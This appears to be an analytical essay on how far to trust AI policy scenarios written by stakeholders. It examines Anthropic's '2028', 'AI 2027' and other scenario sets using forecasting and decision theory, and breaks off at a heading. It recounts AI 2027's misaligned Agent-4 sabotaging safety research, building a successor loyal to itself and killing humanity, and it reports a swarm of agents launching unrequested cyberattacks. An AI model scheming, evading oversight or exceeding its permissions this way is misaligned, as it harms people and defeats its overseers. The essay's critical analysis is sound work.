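# How reliable are AI policy scenarios written by interested parties?

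## What a conditional scenario claims, with two AI examples

AI policy scenarios describe how artificial intelligence could develop over the coming years and how government choices could change the result. AI companies, research institutes, campaign groups and governments all publish them. Many are race narratives, which treat AI policy as a contest, usually between the United States and China, that one side must win. People in power read at least some of these scenarios. Vice President JD Vance read one that a small American nonprofit published in 2025, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

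Most people who write AI policy scenarios have a stake in the policies they write about. An AI company gains or loses from rules on chips, and a nonprofit that warns about AI depends on donations from people who share its concern. Some think a detailed story is useful whoever wrote it, because the author has to work out the steps and readers get something specific to criticize. Others think the stake makes the story unreliable, since an author can always pick a future that makes their preferred policy look good. Still others would rather have forecasters or betting markets estimate how likely different outcomes are under each policy. Judging between these views requires care about what kind of claim a scenario makes.

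### Scenarios, forecasts and how to score them

A scenario is a described course of events that its author offers as possible, usually without a probability. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) lays out five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, to help with decisions under deep uncertainty, roughly when nobody can assign trustworthy probabilities to outcomes. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* does something similar for policymakers and includes charts that rate futures on axes such as capability, job displacement and security. A planner can use a set like this to examine how a policy would fare in each future, largely without needing to know which one will happen.

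A forecast is a probability that a clearly checkable event will happen by some date, such as a 30% chance that a Chinese model tops a named ranking at the end of 2028. A conditional forecast is a probability for an outcome given that a stated event happens, such as the same 30% "if Congress passes this bill by December". If Congress doesn't pass the bill by then, the forecast lapses and its accuracy can't be checked.

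A conditional scenario is similar to a conditional forecast but takes the form of a narrative. Its author describes what follows if a government or company adopts a specific policy, or fails to, and often compares two or more alternative futures, called branches. A stakeholder author is one who gains or loses money, power or standing from the policy. The term is not a judgment about honesty, and it applies to charities and academics as well as companies.

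Forecasters measure their error with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Take the probability that the forecaster gave to each possible outcome, compare it with 1 if that outcome happened and with 0 if it didn't, square the gaps and add them up. Suppose someone gives 90% to rain tomorrow, and therefore 10% to a dry day. If it rains, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If it stays dry, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 2 is as bad as it gets, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.5 whatever happens. (Some publications count only one of the two outcomes, which halves all these numbers.)

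Because the errors are squared, a forecaster gets the best (lowest) average score by stating the true probability. If the true chance of rain is p and the forecaster states q, the average score over many such days is 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. A forecaster who correctly believes the chance is 70% will average 0.42 by saying so, but 0.50 by saying 90% to sound decisive. Always saying 50% would also average 0.50. A reckless forecaster can get lucky on one question, so it takes a run of questions to tell skill from luck.

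A scenario without a probability can't be scored for accuracy, because if events turn out differently, its author can correctly reply that it was only one possibility.

### Learning that something happened and making it happen

Suppose a town's fire service sends one engine to a small fire and six to a big one. Someone who hears that six engines went to a house is right to expect heavy damage. They would be wrong to conclude that sending six engines to a small fire would cause heavy damage, or that the town could reduce damage by keeping the engines in the station. The size of the fire determines both how many engines go out and how much burns.

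Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor influences both the action and the outcome, so the two go together even if neither causes the other. The causal effect of sending more engines is the change in damage that results from sending them. Here, sending more engines reduces the damage, but learning that more were sent leads one to expect a bigger fire and more damage.

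A policy can be a sign of an outcome without causing it. Governments tighten rules when they are alarmed, well organised, or on bad terms with another country, and any of those conditions can affect the outcome by itself. Someone who learns in 2027 that Washington has restricted chip sales might reasonably guess that Chinese labs had been catching up. But a policymaker deciding whether to restrict sales needs to know what effect the restriction would have. Readers of a conditional scenario need to know this too, because "do this and that will follow" is a causal claim even when it is phrased as a prediction.

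### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the policy paper *2028* on 14 May 2026. It expects "transformative" AI, which it likens to a country of geniuses in a data center, to arrive by 2028. The paper starts from Anthropic's picture of the present, in which American and allied firms have far more compute (computing capacity, mostly advanced chips, for training and running AI models) than Chinese ones, partly because their chip industry is better and partly because US export controls restrict what China can buy. In this picture, Chinese models nevertheless trail American ones by only months.

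Anthropic attributes this closeness to China's talented researchers and to two workarounds. Chinese labs smuggle in restricted American chips or use them remotely in data centres abroad, which US law doesn't prevent because it covers chip sales but not remote access. They also train their models on the answers of better ones, a method called distillation. Anthropic accuses them of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers.

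In the first branch, US policymakers tighten controls on compute, disrupt distillation and speed up the adoption of AI in democracies. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American lab releases a big advance that year, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. American AI underpins the world economy, Chinese firms compete for customers only in a handful of autocracies, and the US has the leverage to draw Beijing into cooperation on AI governance and trade. Anthropic describes a loop in which the lead attracts allies, the allies enlarge the market for American AI, and the larger market extends the lead.

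In the second branch, policymakers leave the gaps open or loosen the controls. In 2028 Chinese models are a few months behind American ones. Beijing's campaign to put AI into industry and government has gone faster than America's, its hackers have got into more of the infrastructure of the US and other countries, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres are spreading, especially in poorer countries. China can export its own older chips for them because American chips, bought under licence, smuggled or used remotely, are meeting demand at home.

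In the paper's introduction, the second branch has Chinese firms catching up with America and even overtaking it, but in the scenario itself they are still a little behind. The estimates that Anthropic cites for 2026 already put American models only "at least several months" ahead, so on model quality the second branch is close to a two-year continuation of the present. Its bad outcomes come from adoption, hacking and exports.

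The two branches also omit many possible cases. In the first, policymakers do everything on the list, and in the second they do little or go backwards. Neither branch includes a case where policymakers close the chip loopholes but fail to curb distillation, or one where they do everything and Chinese labs are still only six months behind. Because several policies change together, a reader can't tell which of them is supposed to cause the difference in outcomes.

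### The chain of claims

Without the storytelling, Anthropic's paper comes down to seven conditional claims.

1. If the US and its allies tighten and enforce controls on chips, chip-making equipment and data centres abroad, Chinese labs will have much less compute than they otherwise would.
2. If the US punishes and obstructs distillation, Chinese labs will lose the other workaround that keeps them close.
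3. If policymakers do both of these now, American models can be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, with the gap growing.
4. If policymakers leave the gaps open or loosen the controls, Chinese models will be only a few months behind in 2028.
5. If the American lead is that large, democracies will set the rules and norms for AI and American AI will underpin the world economy. If it is small, Beijing will win markets on price and authoritarian governments will shape the norms.
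6. If the lead is that large, the US and its allies will gain in cyber defence and in deterrence. If it is small, AI will give them no security advantage over China.
7. If the lead is that large, labs and governments will have room to be careful and Beijing will be readier to work on AI safety. A neck-and-neck race will push labs in both countries to release models without prudent testing.

Anthropic hedges the benefits of adopting its policies but not the consequences of rejecting them. The good scenario "can be achieved" if policymakers act, and acting now "may" make it possible to lock in the lead, while the bad scenario "happens" if they don't act. By the end, Anthropic drops the hedge and offers its policies as the way "to ensure we land in scenario one".

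The evidence is best for claim 1, on compute, which starts the chain. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei produces 4% of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It points out that China has no access to extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale. It also cites a study which estimates that, with stricter controls, the US would have about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. That estimate is the closest the paper comes to a conditional forecast, though it has no probability attached. On smuggling, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and the *Financial Times* has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia.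 This makes a good case that the workaround exists and is large, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how much of it would survive better enforcement.

Claim 2, on distillation, relies more heavily on quotations. Anthropic quotes a state-owned Chinese outlet that called distillation a "back door" for the country's labs, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut. The most specific figures come from Anthropic's own earlier accusation, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Only Anthropic has the logs, so outsiders can't easily check the figures. A count of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the copying improved the Chinese models, which claim 2 depends on.

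Anthropic's handling of Chinese testimony is itself a judgement about interested parties. The company quotes Chinese executives who say that a shortage of chips is holding them back, including one who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". It dismisses Chinese officials and state media who call the controls futile, on the grounds that they are probably trying to influence American policymakers. That suspicion is fair, but an executive who would like to buy American chips also has a motive to stress how badly he needs them. The "back door" article is stronger evidence, because an embarrassing admission from a state-owned outlet is more credible than a boast.

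The paper's argument depends on claim 3, the 12-to-24-month lead, but Anthropic shows no calculation for it. It does describe a mechanism, in which more compute lets a lab run more experiments, more experiments turn up better algorithms, and the advantage compounds as AI takes over more of AI research. This explains why more compute would lengthen a lead, but not by how much. Chinese labs are already very short of chips and still trail by only months. Either workarounds such as smuggled chips and distillation are helping them enormously, in which case closing the workarounds could open up a long lead, or compute gives less of an advantage than Anthropic believes, in which case it wouldn't. The size of the lead therefore depends on how much of China's closeness comes from smuggled chips, distillation and homegrown skill, which Anthropic doesn't estimate.

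Anthropic answers two objections to this part of the chain. The first is that controls will spur China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls and still haven't caught up. The second is that scarcity will make Chinese labs more inventive. Anthropic accepts that the labs are inventive, but thinks their innovations have not yet made up for the missing compute.

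The evidence is weaker after claim 4. Anthropic gives plenty of evidence of how the Chinese state already uses AI, with mass surveillance in Xinjiang as the main example, and this supports the view that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. But it gives little support to claim 5, that a lead of a year or two lets a country write the world's rules. For claim 6, on security, there is a striking result. With help from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. So being first to a capability can matter a great deal for defence.

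For claim 7, on safety, Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Those figures compare the two countries' labs at today's narrow gap, so they don't show whether a wider gap would make American labs more careful or Beijing more willing to talk.

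What Anthropic wants from government maps closely onto the chain. It asks for tighter controls on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chip-making equipment, with bigger enforcement budgets. It asks Congress to make clear in law that distillation attacks are illegal, and it wants to make it easier for American labs to share intelligence about them with each other and with the government. And it wants the Trump administration to keep promoting exports of American AI. (Faster adoption at home is one of the conditions for the good branch, but gets no request of its own.)

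Anthropic has a clear interest in these measures. Chinese labs are its competitors, and the first request would leave them with less compute. The second would protect the product it sells, since the accounts in that accusation were taking answers from Claude. The third would help it find customers. The timing also suited Anthropic. The Decoder points out that the paper came out during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls and cloud access. Anthropic's website lists the paper beside its proposals on economic policy and catastrophic risk. None of this makes any of the seven claims false, but the paper has drawn sharp criticism, including a comparison to religious dogma in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

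### A committee vote and two endings

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a rather different conditional scenario, and the one that Vance read. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, called for more transparency from AI companies when he left, and now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, a group that advises American politicians. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, produced the compute and security forecasts, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts so that people would want to read them.

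They worked forward from the present, one period at a time, asking what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and began again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about a crisis, and took comments from more than 100 people.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models early in 2027, which brings its rival, DeepCent, close behind. By the autumn OpenBrain has Agent-4, a system that outperforms its human researchers and is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers did not intend. The safety team suspects this because Agent-4 does better at some safety research when the team adds random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its capacity to sabotage the work. Tools that look inside the model also suggest that it keeps thinking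 about deception and takeover. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. Then someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The story forks here. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. China, frightened, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the president turns them down because America is winning. Both countries hand their armies and economies over to AI. In 2029 they make peace by replacing their two systems with a joint one, not realising that the systems have struck the deal for their own benefit. In 2030 the joint system kills nearly all humans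 with biological weapons because they are in its way.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them contradicting each other. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker model, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read in English. Its successors turn out to have the right goals. A superintelligent one arrives in April 2028, and the US and China agree on a treaty that summer. Humans stay in control, though a small committee holds most of the power.

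The two endings share the same story up to one vote, but they don't quite isolate its effect. In the slowdown ending, the president also shuts down the AI projects of OpenBrain's American rivals and sells it most of their chips, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The new safety methods also happen to work within months. The race doesn't really stop either, since early in 2028 the president chooses a strategy of beating China outright. So a reader can't credit the happy ending to the decision to slow down.

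In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team had tried for a while to write a good ending that would hold up even if two or three months were too short to make AI safe, but had trouble writing anything realistic because the geopolitics were too hard. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether humanity gets luckier in the slowdown ending than it should, Lifland agreed.

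The race ending came first, and the authors consider it the likelier of the two. Lifland gave several reasons for adding the second. It shows what success would look like and which decisions lead there, writing it was a useful exercise for the authors, and a single ending might have made them look more certain of doom than they were. He also said that having two endings seemed likely to appeal to a wider range of readers. Most scenario authors are less candid about why they include a branch.

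### Stakes, odds and advice

Both sets of authors are stakeholders, but their stakes differ in size and direction. Anthropic has paying customers and Chinese competitors, and it would be better off if Congress did what it asks. The *AI 2027* team would not profit in the same way from any vote in Congress. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, is a nonprofit that names its main funders as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. The team mostly risks its reputation. It advertises its members' forecasting records, which gives them a reason to be accurate, but donors who worry about AI may give more when the story is frightening. One team member also has a financial connection to Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's own announcement, says this member's venture firm was an early investor in the company.

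The two scenarios treat probability very differently. Anthropic gives no number for either branch or for any link between them. It comes closest when it says there is "a high likelihood" that people will look back on 2026 as America's breakaway opportunity, a claim nobody could score for accuracy.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors give odds much more freely, though they too rank the endings without giving them probabilities. They wrote that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board), with medians somewhat later, and that the climb from there to superintelligence could go about five times faster or slower than in the story. Astral Codex Ten suggests reading the whole scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than the team expected. Lifland told AXRP that the particular goals they gave the AI had perhaps a 10%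 or 20% chance of being right. He accepts this because, although a vague story is more likely to be true, a specific one gives people something to argue with.

The title *AI 2027* can mislead readers because the median forecasts are later than 2027. Manifund's *AI Futures Project*, a fundraising page for the group, suggests new endings with longer timelines to show that the team is not confident of such an early date. The team has changed its dates since publication, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that newspapers misreported the changes.

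The two scenarios differ most clearly in whether they openly give advice. Anthropic's good branch openly promotes the policies that lead to it. The introduction to *AI 2027* describes the work as "not a recommendation or exhortation", with accuracy as the goal. In a separate note, its authors say they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending, though they think slowing down is better than racing. Most readers could infer that preference from how badly the race ending turns out, so a branch can work as a recommendation even when it isn't presented as one.

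The two scenarios also disagree about whether a longer lead makes people more careful. Kokotajlo and colleagues, like Anthropic, think that a close race makes people careless. Anthropic's answer is to get further ahead, on the theory in claim 7 that a comfortable lead leaves room for caution. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, America's lead over China widens from two months to three, and the president takes this as a reason to refuse a pause. This doesn't refute Anthropic's theory, because three months is much less than 12 to 24 and a fictional president is not evidence about real ones. But it does show that the step from "we are ahead" to "we have room to be careful" is an assumption, and that people who thought hard about the same situation wrote the opposite. Loss of control over AI, the central danger in *AI 2027*, plays no part in either of Anthropic's branches.

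In July 2026 the same nonprofit, AI Futures Project, published a sequel, *AI 2040*, labelled "a recommendation, not a prediction". It describes a deal between the US and Chinese governments that delays superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, to 2040. Axios reports that the authors want a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries scaling up slowly and AI labs disclosing nearly everything except the models themselves. According to a column by the company Timewell, they give the recommended plan a 3 to 15% chance of happening and racing ahead at full speed a 25 to 50% chance.

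## The case for scenarios written by people with a stake

People who defend interested authors usually start by pointing out that the first scenario planners were not trying to predict anything. Herman Kahn began writing scenarios in the 1950s at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) describes how Kahn set out different sequences of events that could lead to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. He wanted to show the Air Force that many outcomes were possible and that some were much better than others. He called the sequences hypothetical and gave them no probabilities.

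Pierre Wack brought the scenario method to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell and made it famous there in 1972. His team wrote two scenarios for international oil up to the year 2000. Unlike Kahn's scenarios, which were chains of events, Wack's described how things might stand at the end, however the world got there. He wanted to change how senior managers saw their business. He thought they used statistical forecasts as a kind of drug, and he refused to add probabilities because they would make his scenarios look like forecasts.

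If that is the purpose, an author's stake matters less, because a self-interested person can still point out a real possibility the reader had missed. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005. A team from outside the leadership wrote three futures, including one in which the center linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the team's futures and wrote their own, which kept the old assumptions. The center later formed alliances with industry and created a chief technologist's post, much as the rejected future had suggested.

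This is only one case, and one of the people who studied it had spent more than thirty years at NASA. The center might have turned to commercial partners anyway. It is also a warning that the leaders, who had the most at stake, wrote futures that suited them. Millett, who worked on more than 100 scenario projects, similarly saw teams and executives drift towards scenarios that matched their company's culture and wishes, which is partly why he thinks probabilities often help.

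Shell also wrote its scenarios for itself, so it suffered the consequences if Wack's work misled anyone. When Anthropic writes a scenario for Congress, other people bear much of the harm from a mistake, so the scenario's defenders need a better argument than Shell's example.

### Asking what happens next

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* offers a case for scenarios written by people with a stake. Scenario scrutiny means taking a policy proposal and trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each person, company or government in the story is doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If nobody can write such a story, something is probably wrong with the proposal.

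The idea that governments should retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI rests on an optimistic assumption that there will be other jobs for them to move to. Writing a scenario brings this assumption out. Retraining worked, more or less, for earlier technologies because the workers moved to jobs that the machines couldn't do. In a scenario where AI can do all office work, they might move to manual jobs, but the writer then has to say how many such jobs there are and how long it will take AI researchers to automate those too.

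The group also tests laws that make AI companies liable for harm. It adds such a law to *AI 2027* at the point where OpenBrain suspects its best system and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The law barely changes the choice OpenBrain faces. The group accepts that liability might matter in other futures, or as a small part of a bigger package. But it suggests that anyone defending a small measure should ask how much they had to change their usual picture of the future for the measure to make a difference.

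The best evidence for the method is a mistake the group caught in its own work. While drafting *AI 2040*, the group wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. It then realised that neither country would be able to check whether the other was cheating, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. The group added a crash programme to build that technology, and this changed which policies it wanted governments to pursue now.

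Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the finished plan, in which the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that the other side can inspect. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. They assume that China hides the remaining 1.5% and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. By their calculation, this would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage, which limits how long the slowdown can safely last. Someone who thinks 98.5% is too high can dispute that figure and work out how a lower one would affect the plan.

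The same questions are awkward for Anthropic. The AI Futures Project gives "beat China" as an example of a goal whose consequences few people have thought through, and quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead. Anthropic answers that the US would use the lead to draw Beijing into cooperation. But it also says that Chinese labs already respond to a shortage of chips with smuggling and thousands of fake accounts. In *AI 2027*, China falls behind and steals OpenBrain's model. Anthropic needs to explain why a much bigger gap would make Beijing more willing to talk rather than more likely to steal.

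But authors who judge their own scenarios can be too lenient. *AI 2040* assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while everyone else has to behave believably, including by trying to thwart the US. So the authors worked hard on whether China would agree to a deal, but mostly assumed that an American president would propose one. They do at least give odds, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report as a 5 to 20% chance that something like the plan happens. This is a little higher than the range Timewell gave. Lawfare has an interview about why he has already changed his estimate.

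On the AI Futures Project blog, a reader objected that it makes little sense to ask whether governments are following their interests when President Trump sets tariffs and export controls on a whim. One of the group's members said in the replies that a plan may depend on someone acting against their interests, as long as its author says so and argues that they will. Another reader complained that every scenario assumes, without saying so, who has the authority to decide and who will obey without enforcement.

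The group also admits that a scenario doesn't show which parts its author is sure of, and that a busy official can read a list of principles faster. It adds that writing a scenario can make its author overconfident, since people tend to think that events they can easily imagine are more likely. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid, which a client should insist on seeing but shouldn't treat as enough reason to hire the builder.

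### Inside knowledge and open argument

Another defence is that people with a stake often know the most. Wack and his colleagues were oil experts. His main associate, Ted Newland, told Millett that the Shell scenarios depended so heavily on their experience in oil that he didn't see how other industries could use the method. AI companies know how much a new model improved when they doubled the compute, which experiments failed, and what they plan to release next.

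OpenAI and Google have become more secretive about their models. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that in 2020 OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data. In 2022 Google published its findings on how a model's ability grows with compute and data. Now that the companies share less, a reader who ignores everything they write about the future will miss information that nobody else can provide.

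But inside knowledge covers only part of the argument in a paper like Anthropic's. The company is well placed to judge how much compute speeds up research, and it holds the logs of the alleged copying, but it has no such advantage in judging how Beijing will react to a large American lead or whether that lead would let democracies write the world's rules. Knowing how a system works doesn't guarantee good predictions about it. The companies also created much of the gap between what they know and what outsiders know. They could publish the evidence and let others build scenarios from it, which is roughly what Noahpinion's recommendations call for.

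Defenders also say that open advocacy is easier to deal with than hidden advocacy. When a company lobbies an official in private, its critics can't hear the argument or correct it, but they can attack each claim in an argument it publishes. Critics have challenged both of the AI Futures Project's big scenarios this way.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, goes through the story almost month by month. Its author agrees with much of it but rejects the idea that a single company would pull well ahead, because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and read their rivals' papers. He also thinks only the race ending is realistic and calls the slowdown ending "an exercise in hope". Pethokoukis (2026), who writes for people who favour faster growth, argues in *Superintelligence soon* that the economics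 of *AI 2040* are weak even for a reader who accepts its technology.

The authors have also publicly changed some of their views. *AI 2040* centres on a deal with China, but later in the month it came out, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He reasons that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too.

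All this depends on critics having the facts and readers seeing the criticism. Critics of *2028* don't have Anthropic's logs, and a congressional aide who reads the paper may never come across ChinAI's attack on it. One supporter of the AI Futures Project complained on its blog that ordinary readers have no agreed institutions to tell them which critics deserve a hearing. Critics can answer a published scenario, which is an advantage over private lobbying, but a reader who sees only the scenario doesn't benefit from their answers.

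### Why a hedge needs more than one future

The most precise argument for scenarios is that they can help someone choose well without knowing which future is coming. Suppose that compute decides who leads in AI in future 1 but matters much less in future 2. Policy A puts everything into chip controls, policy B puts everything into adoption and security at home, and the hedge does some of each. The table gives each option an invented payoff in both futures, along with its regret, which is how far that payoff falls short of the best option's payoff in the same future.

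| Option | Payoff in future 1 | Payoff in future 2 | Regret in future 1 | Regret in future 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Policy B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hedge | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The hedge is not the best choice in either future, but it is a robust option, meaning that it does acceptably in both.

Let p be the probability of future 1. Policy A yields 10p on average and the hedge always yields 7, so A is better only if p is more than 70%. By the same reasoning, B is better than the hedge only if p is less than 30%. An official who thinks p is between 30% and 70% can choose the hedge without settling on an exact number.

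However, a small regret doesn't by itself make the hedge the best choice. If the hedge yielded only 4, its largest regret would be 6, still lower than the 10 for either policy. But A would do better on average whenever p was above 40%, and B whenever p was below 60%, so at any probability at least one of them would beat the hedge on average. A cautious official might still accept the hedge's lower average to avoid the worst case.

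Suppose an author who favours policy A describes only future 1. Readers see that A yields 10, the hedge yields 7 and B yields nothing. The hedge then looks like a weaker version of A, and readers can't see its advantage, even though the author has written nothing false.

Anthropic's two branches have this problem. Both assume that compute matters as much as Anthropic thinks it does, so the paper compares two policies within one future, or one column of the table. A hedge would be useful in the missing case, where China stays close whatever Washington does. A reader could fill in the missing column from other interested authors' scenarios, but each author would choose their own payoffs as well as their own futures, so the numbers might not be comparable.

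### Five futures instead of two

*The future of AI*, written by Özcan and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios instead of relying on only two branches. It sorts them by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete. In Plateau, progress stalls and AI ends up as useful, narrow tools. In Big AI, a few companies control capable systems. Arms Race covers competition between the US and China, Diplomacy covers international cooperation, and Takeoff covers AI that automates its own improvement.

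Each of the five scenarios has two endings, which don't always depend on policy. In Plateau, they depend on whether one company's huge training run succeeds. If it disappoints, investment collapses but people keep using cheap and helpful AI. If it works, a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download, somebody removes the safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. No government chooses between those results, so an official has to ask how a policy would do in both.

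The Centre also lists the assumptions behind each scenario, so readers can reject the scenarios whose assumptions fail. Plateau assumes that a shortage of good data will stop progress by late 2026, and that hasn't happened.

To build the set, the team started with 25 factors that could affect big decisions and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions. One was whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Others covered treaties, misuse and whether AI can speed up its own research. The nine questions give 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. Anthropic's two branches, one with a lead of a few months and the other with a lead of one to two years, differ roughly in their answer to one of these questions.

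The Centre for Future Generations admits that it used judgement in deciding which scenarios to discard. For example, it left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought the misuse cases were more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it thought the omitted futures were unlikely. That is a reasonable choice, but it probably makes these models look worse in the set than the team thinks they are.

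The Centre for Future Generations then used the five scenarios to look for robust policies. Evaluators scored more than forty policies for Europe on urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the scenarios, and the Centre kept twenty. One is a single EU capital market, which *AI Preparedness* describes as critical in Big AI and Arms Race, essential in Takeoff, and useful but less urgent in Plateau. The Centre flagged a policy as potentially controversial when three or more evaluators saw a serious downside in some scenario.

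The Centre has a stake as well, since it gains standing if Europe adopts its ideas, and it both wrote the futures and graded the policies. It also warns officials against adopting only some of the twenty policies, because they depend on each other. If that's right, the hedge is a large and expensive programme, and each policy's good marks across the five futures are weaker evidence of what it would achieve alone.

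The UK government separates policies from scenarios more strictly. It built its five scenarios from six major uncertainties and assumed no new action by Britain in any of the five, so that officials can add a policy and see what changes.

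## The case for discounting such scenarios

An author who wants a particular policy can mislead readers about what it would do without writing anything false, so people who distrust scenarios by interested authors don't need to show that anyone lied. Anthropic has enough at stake to raise this worry. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the company is preparing to sell shares to the public, has made a profit two quarters in a row and talks of a potential market of $30 trillion. Researchers in other fields have measured how far sponsorship sways conclusions, but an average doesn't help a reader find the slant in a single paper.

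### How a true story can mislead

A scenario's author chooses which futures to compare, and almost any policy looks good next to a bad enough alternative. In *2028*, the alternative to Anthropic's package is to do little or to loosen the controls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the package would give American labs a 12-month lead, enforcing the existing rules would give them ten months, and doing nothing would give them three. A reader who sees only the package and doing nothing would credit the package with nine extra months, although it adds only two to what enforcing the existing rules would achieve.

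An author also decides which policy the story depends on. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools that make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The *2028* paper lists four fronts in the competition: model intelligence, adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability. Anthropic ranks intelligence first, accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster, and leaves stability for another time. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why model quality should be decisive when manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances also make a country powerful. An essay in Lawfare goes further and calls the idea that denying rivals access keeps the US ahead a fallacy. Chips may still matter most, but a story in which they decide everything isn't evidence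 that they do.

Interested parties can leave out the risks of the future they favour. In Anthropic's good future, China falls one to two years behind and does nothing drastic in response. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that if Beijing thought American firms were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the lead became permanent. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, who feels he has no choice but to join the race and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One researcher's post is weak evidence about a whole country, but Anthropic's good future doesn't account for people who feel this way.

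Anthropic's good branch also leaves out accidents with American AI, though it has American labs releasing ever stronger models. Four months after the paper came out, in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. The incident came after Anthropic's paper, but Amodei had been writing about loss of control well before it.

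A deadline can change the case for a policy even when the policy's effects stay the same. Suppose tighter chip controls would hold China back for five years but push it to build a chip industry that is stronger after ten. The controls look wise if AI transforms the world in 2028 and harmful if it does so in 2038. A near deadline also makes waiting for better evidence look reckless, which helps an author whose evidence is incomplete. Anthropic denies that the competition has a finish line and describes it as an ongoing contest for advantage, but that is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's last paragraph that policymakers' decisions this year "will determine the future of transformative AI".

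### Why detail persuades

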